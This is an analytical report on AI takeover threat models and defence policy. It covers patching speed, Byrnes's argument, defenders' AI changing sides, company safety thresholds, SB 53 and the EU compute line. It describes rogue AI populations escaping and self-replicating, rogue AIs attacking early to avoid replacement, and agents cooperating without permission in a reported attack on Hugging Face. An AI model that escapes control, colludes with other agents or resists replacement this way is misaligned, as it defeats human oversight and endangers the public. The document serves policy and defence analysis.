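Defenders have to find a flaw, fix it and get the fix onto every affected machine. By autumn 2026, AI had made finding flaws much faster. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reports that major technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of Linux, a widely used operating system, had patched over a thousand in one month. British officials had not yet seen a matching rise in the exploitation of flaws.

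Three weeks later the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The two statements may be compatible, because the attackers were using weaknesses defenders already knew about. Martin quotes the agency's example of a forgotten key, the kind of mistake that might once have gone unnoticed for years but an AI agent can now find in minutes. The agency said that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

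A simple comparison of resources does not explain these attacks well. The victims had enough capable AI, but they had left known weaknesses in place, and attackers found these with cheap open models. Basic security measures would have stopped most of the attacks without any AI, so much of the defenders' advantage goes unused. The attackers were people, however, and a rogue AI population might keep attacking a target when a criminal would move on to an easier one.

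Their tools may also get better soon. Two AI models solved the hardest hacking test that the AI Security Institute had built, although nobody had planted a flaw in it for them to find. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* describes this as a significant step up, and on 1 December the NCSC called for a response. The advice to organisations was to expose fewer systems to the internet and to install fixes within hours.

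The PHP flaws show why that is hard. AI worked well for finding them, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem on the same day as Calif, which supports the suspicion that similar models tend to find the same flaws. Fixing them was much slower. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the repair changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code.

AI-assisted searching for flaws can even slow down fixing them. The PHP Foundation said its security team had worked through more than 100 reports since July that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. AI helps to sort the reports, but a person makes every decision and works on every patch. If a team can fix five flaws a month and AI finds 50, doubling the compute used to search only lengthens the queue of unfixed flaws.

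Installing fixes is the slowest step because it depends on millions of separate owners. The PHP developers told the largest web hosts about the fix before releasing it publicly on 21 October. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) says this helped avert a wave of hacks, but that much of the internet was still vulnerable at the end of the month. PHP 8.1 and older versions get no official fix, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker*.

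Suppose ten million servers have a flaw and a tenth of them run versions that nobody will fix. If half of the other servers that are still vulnerable get the fix each month, about 140,000 of them remain open after six months, along with the million that nobody will fix. Almost nine-tenths of the servers are then protected, but the ones that matter to a rogue population looking for new machines are the roughly 1.14 million still open.

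Attackers first tried to exploit the PHP flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), by the security company CrowdSec, counted attempts from 1,187 internet addresses in the first five days. It found no mass exploitation, because no public attack worked reliably on an ordinary PHP setup. Almost four hours before the official fix, CrowdSec released a filter that blocked the attack. Such filters let defenders protect a server before its owner installs anything.

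The PHP case was therefore a qualified success for the defenders, who were partly lucky that the flaws were so hard to exploit. *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) describes another serious flaw that became public two days after the October release. Four weeks later, PHP had still not released the fix.

### Byrnes's argument that good AI may not stop bad AI

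Steven Byrnes has doubts that go beyond slow patching. *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (Byrnes, 2022) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. Byrnes argues that, contrary to many people's hopes, powerful, well-behaved AGIs would in many scenarios fail to protect the world from dangerous ones, even if they were just as capable.

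Defenders may not be able to use their full advantage, because attack may be easier than defence, as with weapons that need to succeed only once. People may also not trust their own AGI enough to let it act. An AGI might propose an effective plan that nobody understands, and a sensible government would hesitate to approve it, since a dangerous AGI could propose the same plan for its own reasons.

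Laws and morals also restrict the defenders, while a rogue population can steal computers and lie to people when that is useful. For example, a company's agents can't break into a stranger's television box to delete a rogue copy, even if that would help the owner, and most people would be alarmed if they were allowed to. Responsible developers are also reluctant to use AGIs aggressively. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would make up for these handicaps.

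He sees only extreme ways out. People could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI. They could build friendly AGIs that act without human permission and that nobody can correct, which would be disastrous if the AGIs turned out to be unfriendly. Or people might build an enormous defence system after an AGI had caused a catastrophe. He thinks governments and developers are unlikely to do any of these well.

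Some of this already applies to weaker AI. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises an argument by Dave Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC. A successful break-in gives an attacking agent a clear signal that it has succeeded, but defence has no equivalent. Defensive actions also take place on live systems, where a bad patch can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. A person therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it. Chismon concludes that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and that nobody has made autonomous defence safe enough to rely on.

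Byrnes's argument is strongest for mass-casualty weapons, for the same reasons that support an absolute threshold. It is weaker for a takeover, which defenders can prevent by keeping the rogue population too small to win, even if some agents survive. They can do much of this by ordinary means, such as closing accounts, seizing servers and refusing to rent out chips, which require less trust in AI than Byrnes's extreme options do.

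The defenders' limits can also loosen. Legislatures can pass emergency laws, and people who refuse to let AI change a firewall today may allow it when the alternative is losing the network. These changes might come too late, but *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives some reason for hope. It argues that early rogue AIs might attack while they are still weaker than humanity. An AI that expects its developer to replace it within months might prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat, and others might overestimate themselves. Failed attacks would show people the danger while humanity was still much stronger.

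But this hope relies on the rogue AIs being desperate or foolish, and a failed attack could still kill many people. A population that can survive quietly on rented servers has less reason to hurry than a model awaiting replacement. If it waits, the defenders may get no warning and so keep their restrictions in place. They can mobilise earlier only if they act on weaker evidence, which means accepting some false alarms.

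Pilz and colleagues are more optimistic about large AI developers, which could offer automatic threat detection to everyone else and run far more copies of their models than an attacker could. This would address defenders' lack of resources, but it does little if they don't trust AI agents to act without human approval, because even a million agents could then act only as fast as people approved their actions.

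### When the defenders' own AI fails or changes sides

That lack of trust is reasonable when AI is unreliable. Suppose a company's AI makes 1,000 security changes a day, and one change in 10,000 takes down something important. The company has an outage every ten days on average, even if no one attacks it. If staff spend five minutes checking each change, the checks take about 83 hours of work a day, or about ten full-time people. Checking every change also slows the company's response to an attack.

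Defenders can compromise by letting AI act alone where mistakes are easy to undo. The NCSC advises them to consider how far an action reaches, how much harm it could do, how critical the system is, and whether the result is predictable and reversible. Defenders could reasonably automate blocking one suspicious address for an hour, but not rewriting a power station's controls.

It would be far worse if the defenders' AI joined the rogue population. The table starts with a rogue population that has 0.1% of the world's compute and commits all of it, and defenders who commit 1% of theirs. It assumes that AI runs on all the defenders' chips and that any AI that changes sides takes its chips with it.

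| What happens to the defenders' AI | Population's share of committed compute |
|---|---|
| All of it works | 9% |
| A quarter of the committed AI is useless | 12% |
| A tenth of the committed AI changes sides | 18% |
| A tenth of all their AI changes sides | 92% |

The last row is much worse because the defenders' uncommitted resources are now counted on the rogue agents' side, which makes having many chips a danger as well as an advantage. An AI that answers customers' questions does nothing for the defenders until somebody reassigns it, but it could start helping the rogue agents immediately.

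That row is an extreme case. The owners still control the buildings and the electricity, so they can shut down AI that has changed sides if they notice in time. But they may not know which AI has changed sides, and they may hesitate to switch off a tenth of the world's AI if hospitals and banks depend on it.

The danger described in Cold Takes depends on AIs coordinating, which would first require them to find and trust each other. An agent that receives an invitation to rebel can't easily tell whether it comes from a rogue population or from an investigator, and investigators can read the messages of agents on their own machines. A method that let AIs reliably verify each other's intentions might also help people verify those intentions.

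Hundreds of agents cooperated without permission in the attack on Hugging Face, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on defenders' AIs refusing to help rogue ones. But those agents were all running in the same company's test, and it would probably be harder to persuade an AI that works for a bank to help a stranger's escaped agents.

Defenders can reduce the risk by using models from several developers, so that one fault is less likely to affect all of them, and by ensuring that no AI controls the means of shutting down a data centre. Both precautions have drawbacks. For example, a company that uses three models has to test and maintain all three, and a weaker model may miss attacks that the best one would have caught.

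## How safety policies and laws set their thresholds

The rules in force in December 2026 mostly use absolute thresholds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that lists dangerous abilities and the precautions the company plans once a model has them. Laws in California and the European Union add thresholds for harm and for training compute. Some of these rules make comparisons with older tools, past progress or rival companies' models, but they don't compare a rogue population with its defenders.

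### The companies' thresholds

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had begun rewriting the framework after the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. The table paraphrases the thresholds in these documents, using version 3.0 for Google DeepMind.

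| Company | Weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Lower: significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, a chemical or biological weapon that could be catastrophic. Higher: replaces the rare experts that a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or progress has doubled, plausibly because of AI |
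| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help, beyond the tools of 2021, in making a known biological or chemical threat. Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or does all the work without people | High: worth as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher, compared with 2024. Critical: fully automated research, shown by a superhuman AI scientist or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |
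| Google DeepMind | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Has substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates, or can fully automate any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost |

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* added "tracked" levels to these critical ones and merged the category for AI research with the one for misaligned AI.

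When a model crosses a threshold, the company mainly has to add safeguards. OpenAI will not deploy a model rated High until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and a model rated Critical needs safeguards even during development. At Anthropic's lower weapons threshold, the company filters users' requests and the model's answers, vets anyone it exempts from the filters, and protects the weights from theft. At Google DeepMind, an internal body must approve a written safety case before the company deploys a model broadly, according to ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.

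Self-replication used to play a larger role in these policies. Anthropic's first version, in 2023, made autonomous replication and adaptation a trigger for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company changed it to a checkpoint that would only prompt more testing, because it no longer thought those abilities, at the levels it had first considered, called for the stronger safeguards. The current version has no replication threshold. Axios reported in *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) that OpenAI lists replication among its "research" categories. These are separate from the categories with High and Critical levels.

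Anthropic does have a threshold for another kind of autonomy. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. These systems operate inside an organisation that still believes it controls them.

### Which models have reached them

Anthropic gives its strongest models the safeguards for the lower weapons threshold because it can't confidently rule out that they have passed it. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the higher threshold, though with substantial uncertainty about the risk. OpenAI began treating its strongest models as High for biology in July 2025, also as a precaution.

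OpenAI's framework has a third category, hacking, in which OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol and earlier models no higher than High. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI designated its Astra model Critical, the first to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for the release rather than abandoning it. Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used.

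Applying even a written threshold takes a lot of judgement. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that if this did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean...*, 2026). Another view in the article was that the threshold might require a more severe kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

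Anthropic's threshold for AI research is even harder to apply. The policy defines double the rate of progress as two years' worth of progress in one. If compute and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, the usual gain is 9-fold, and double the rate means an 81-fold gain. Zinner (2026) describes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* how METR calculated that figures in Anthropic's unpublished August risk report imply that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. In the same example, that would be a 76-fold gain.

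METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models posed a low catastrophic risk but had plausibly crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Outsiders can't settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

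On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a regulatory filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it has observed. Counting expected doublings makes the threshold more useful as an early warning but harder for outsiders to check.

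Anthropic does not have to stop if this threshold is met. The company plans to log all critical AI development, use AI to search the logs for threats, pursue ambitious security research, and have outside experts review its risk reports. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

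In October, Google DeepMind said that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, which would put the company below its own acceleration level as worded in version 3.0. Its chief's November remarks about recursive self-improvement are harder to reconcile with that.

In each case the company decides whether its own model has crossed the threshold. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that outside organisations tested GPT-5.5 for biology and hacking, but none tested it for self-improvement. It argues that companies with so much money at stake shouldn't make the final decision.

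### Fixed and moving baselines

Several of these thresholds are relative in form. OpenAI measures a novice's uplift against the tools of 2021, and its researchers' productivity against 2024 levels. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold depends on what a team would need if the best AI models were those of 2023.

Because these baselines are fixed to a date, the thresholds work almost like absolute ones. If a rival publishes a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, the 2021 baseline doesn't change, so a second model that explains the same thing still counts as dangerous. If the baseline were whatever is available today, the second model would add nothing to it. Dated baselines therefore prevent the problem described earlier, in which each new model looks harmless compared with the last one.

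The baseline for AI research has two parts. Progress must be twice what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace as easy ideas ran out, but AI keeps it steady. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before, so the threshold isn't met. Anthropic revised the policy in July to make this clear. It reasons that progress may never accelerate if other factors keep cancelling out the help from AI.

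That is reasonable for detecting runaway progress. The danger of a rogue population depends more on whether the laboratories are pulling ahead of it, and a laboratory that needs AI's help to keep its old pace may still be pulling ahead.

### Competitor clauses

OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its requirements for a High or Critical ability if another developer releases a system with that ability but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

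Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the company's policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow those recommendations if its competitors don't. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies heavily on the risks its competitors pose to justify going ahead, its board and an independent trust must both approve, and the company must publish its reasoning.

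Some of Anthropic's clauses have the opposite effect and can commit it to delay. If Anthropic has a clear lead in developing a model that meets the AI research threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed them, delaying if necessary. But the first clause doesn't apply when several laboratories are close together, because none has a clear lead, and the second doesn't apply if even one competitor with such a model lacks strong safeguards.

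Anthropic defends this approach by arguing that the world's risk depends on every developer. If a careful company stops development while the rest continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on leading models. Strict filters also annoy honest customers for little benefit if an attacker can get the same help from a model without any.

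An obvious objection to thresholds based on marginal risk is that each company can cite the others' models. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, TheZvi's critique of OpenAI's policy, makes the general point that "Reality does not grade on a curve." If two companies each sell a model that would enable the same attack, withdrawing only one would change nothing. Both companies can therefore truthfully report that their marginal risk is close to zero, although together they make the attack possible.

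OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer only partly answers this. It only has to exceed the safeguards of the least protective developer, and those may be close to nothing for an open-weight model, because users can remove them. Anthropic has a better check, since it must also estimate in its risk reports what the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices. Both companies in the example would then have to report a high risk, but doing so wouldn't oblige either to withdraw its model.

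Whether a competitor clause makes sense depends on the kind of harm. A human attacker can choose the least protected model, so one careless company can undo much of what the others do. The risk of escape, however, adds up across companies. Suppose five companies each have a 0.1% chance per year of letting a model escape with strong safeguards and a 1% chance with weak ones. If all five have strong safeguards, the chance of at least one escape per year is 0.5%. If one relaxes, it rises to 1.4%, and if all five do, to 4.9%. Even when one company is careless, each of the others can still remove almost as much risk by keeping its safeguards strong. It is therefore at least arguable that a company should be allowed to relax its filters after a rival's release, but a rival's carelessness doesn't justify guarding its own models less carefully against escape.

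### Harm levels in California

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, sets its threshold by harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime such as theft or murder without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks.

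This is a much lower level of harm than the companies use. OpenAI's framework concerns the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold concerns events as bad as COVID-19 or worse.

The law's limit applies to a "single incident", so a rogue population could take $10 billion through 10,000 unconnected frauds of $1 million each without coming near it. One theft the size of the $1.5 billion Bybit hack would exceed it. The law is therefore better suited to sudden disasters than to a steady run of smaller crimes.

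SB 53 also has a baseline. It excludes risks from information that is already public in a substantially similar form, unless the source is a foundation model, the kind of general-purpose AI the law covers. A developer can therefore discount a risk if a textbook contains similar information, but can't use a rival's chatbot as an excuse, as competitor clauses allow.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, so an escape that hurt nobody would not qualify on that basis. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls could count separately if the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Under the 15-day deadline, a population that doubles every three days could grow 32-fold before the report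 was due.

### The EU's compute line

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, and its provider must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A provider can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. SB 53 applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

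The Act uses an absolute threshold to stand in for a relative standard, since it defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The threshold fits that standard less well as AI progresses. Suppose the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every nine months, the rate that Pilz and colleagues cite for image recognition. After three years, 10^25 operations would produce a model as able as one that needed 1.6 × 10^26 at the start, and an ability that used to require 10^25 operations would require only about 6 × 10^23.

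The threshold is then too high for anyone worried about a fixed level of ability, because models with that ability can stay well below it. It is also too low for anyone worried about the most advanced models, because it covers many ordinary ones. The Commission can amend the threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware, but it would have to lower it to address the first concern and raise it to address the second.

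Small models illustrate the first problem. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of data. A model with 9 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.6 × 10^24 operations, not counting any used to generate the data. That is about a sixth of the EU's threshold and a sixtieth of California's, yet models of this size are the most likely to spread across television boxes.

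The Act's preamble mentions loss of control, including the risk that models copy themselves or train other models. The EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that signatories must assess. It describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. But companies define their own levels of risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, has separate tiers for loss of control alongside those for hacking, weapons and manipulation.

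### Populations already outside control

None of these rules sets a threshold for the number of agents already outside human control, the money they have, or their share of the world's compute. Anthropic's February report considers how a model might copy itself out of the company and operate on its own, but the aim is to estimate how likely that is, not how dangerous the resulting population would be after a year. The EU's threshold is based on the compute used to train a model, so it doesn't account for how many copies exist.

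The duties also fall on developers. A rogue population with 20,000 H100-equivalents in one place could perform 10^25 operations in about six days at peak speed in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training, and it would presumably not notify the Commission. If the population ran an open-weight model, the model's developer might have met every requirement before publishing the weights and no longer have any control over them.

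This gap is understandable, because companies can control what they build and no rogue population was publicly known when the rules were written. But officials who discovered one could not use these rules to decide whether 1,000 agents or 1,000,000 would be an emergency.

### What officials would monitor under each view

On the absolute view, officials should test models before release, especially before developers publish the weights, and protect models that exceed a threshold from theft. On the relative view, they should track who is using chips, where illicit money goes, and how ready defenders are.

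| Indicator | Mainly serves | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of weapons and hacking ability | Absolute view | Models may hide abilities or gain them later from better tools |
| Security of unreleased weights | Absolute view | A secure laboratory doesn't protect against open-weight models |
| Unexplained use of rented or hijacked chips | Relative view | Most suspicious customers are ordinary criminals or innocent |
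| Payments to accounts linked with agents | Relative view | Officials may not know whether people control the accounts |
| Time needed to install fixes, detect outbreaks and close accounts | Relative view | Drills may go better than a real emergency |

Officials who relied on either view alone would make mistakes, as two hypothetical populations show. The first has 50 agents running a model that can help make a biological weapon. It uses 25 H100-equivalents, about 0.0001% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so officials who monitored only shares would ignore it. The second has a million agents running a small model that is good at fraud but can't help with weapons or research. It needs about 25,000 H100-equivalents, and officials who relied only on ability tests would consider its model safe.

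Each view also produces false alarms. A test may flag a model for helping attackers use a disease against which defenders have already stockpiled a good vaccine. A country that gets better at finding rogue agents may seem to have a growing problem because the measured share rises.

Testing before release can also come too late, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested at the time. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater autonomy or research risks than those it has already analysed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would place independent evaluators inside companies and limit the speed of AI development to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

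Counting a hidden population is harder than testing a model, but ecologists have a method that could help. Suppose two teams search independently for rogue accounts. The first finds 200, the second finds 150, and 30 are on both lists. The second team found 15% of the first team's accounts, so if its 150 accounts are also 15% of all rogue accounts, the total is about 1,000. The estimate will be too low if both teams miss the agents that hide best, which is likely if they use similar tools.

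Defensive readiness is easier to measure because defenders can examine themselves without first finding any rogue agents. Officials could record how many days it takes to get an urgent fix onto 90% of servers, or what fraction of DNA orders suppliers screen. They could also ask how much compute large companies could reassign to defence within a week. Some companies already publish related figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much AI research the company's AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it allocates its compute. These figures are meant to show how fast Anthropic is developing AI. For estimating the resources a rogue population would face, it would be more useful to report how much compute Anthropic could put into defence, and how soon.
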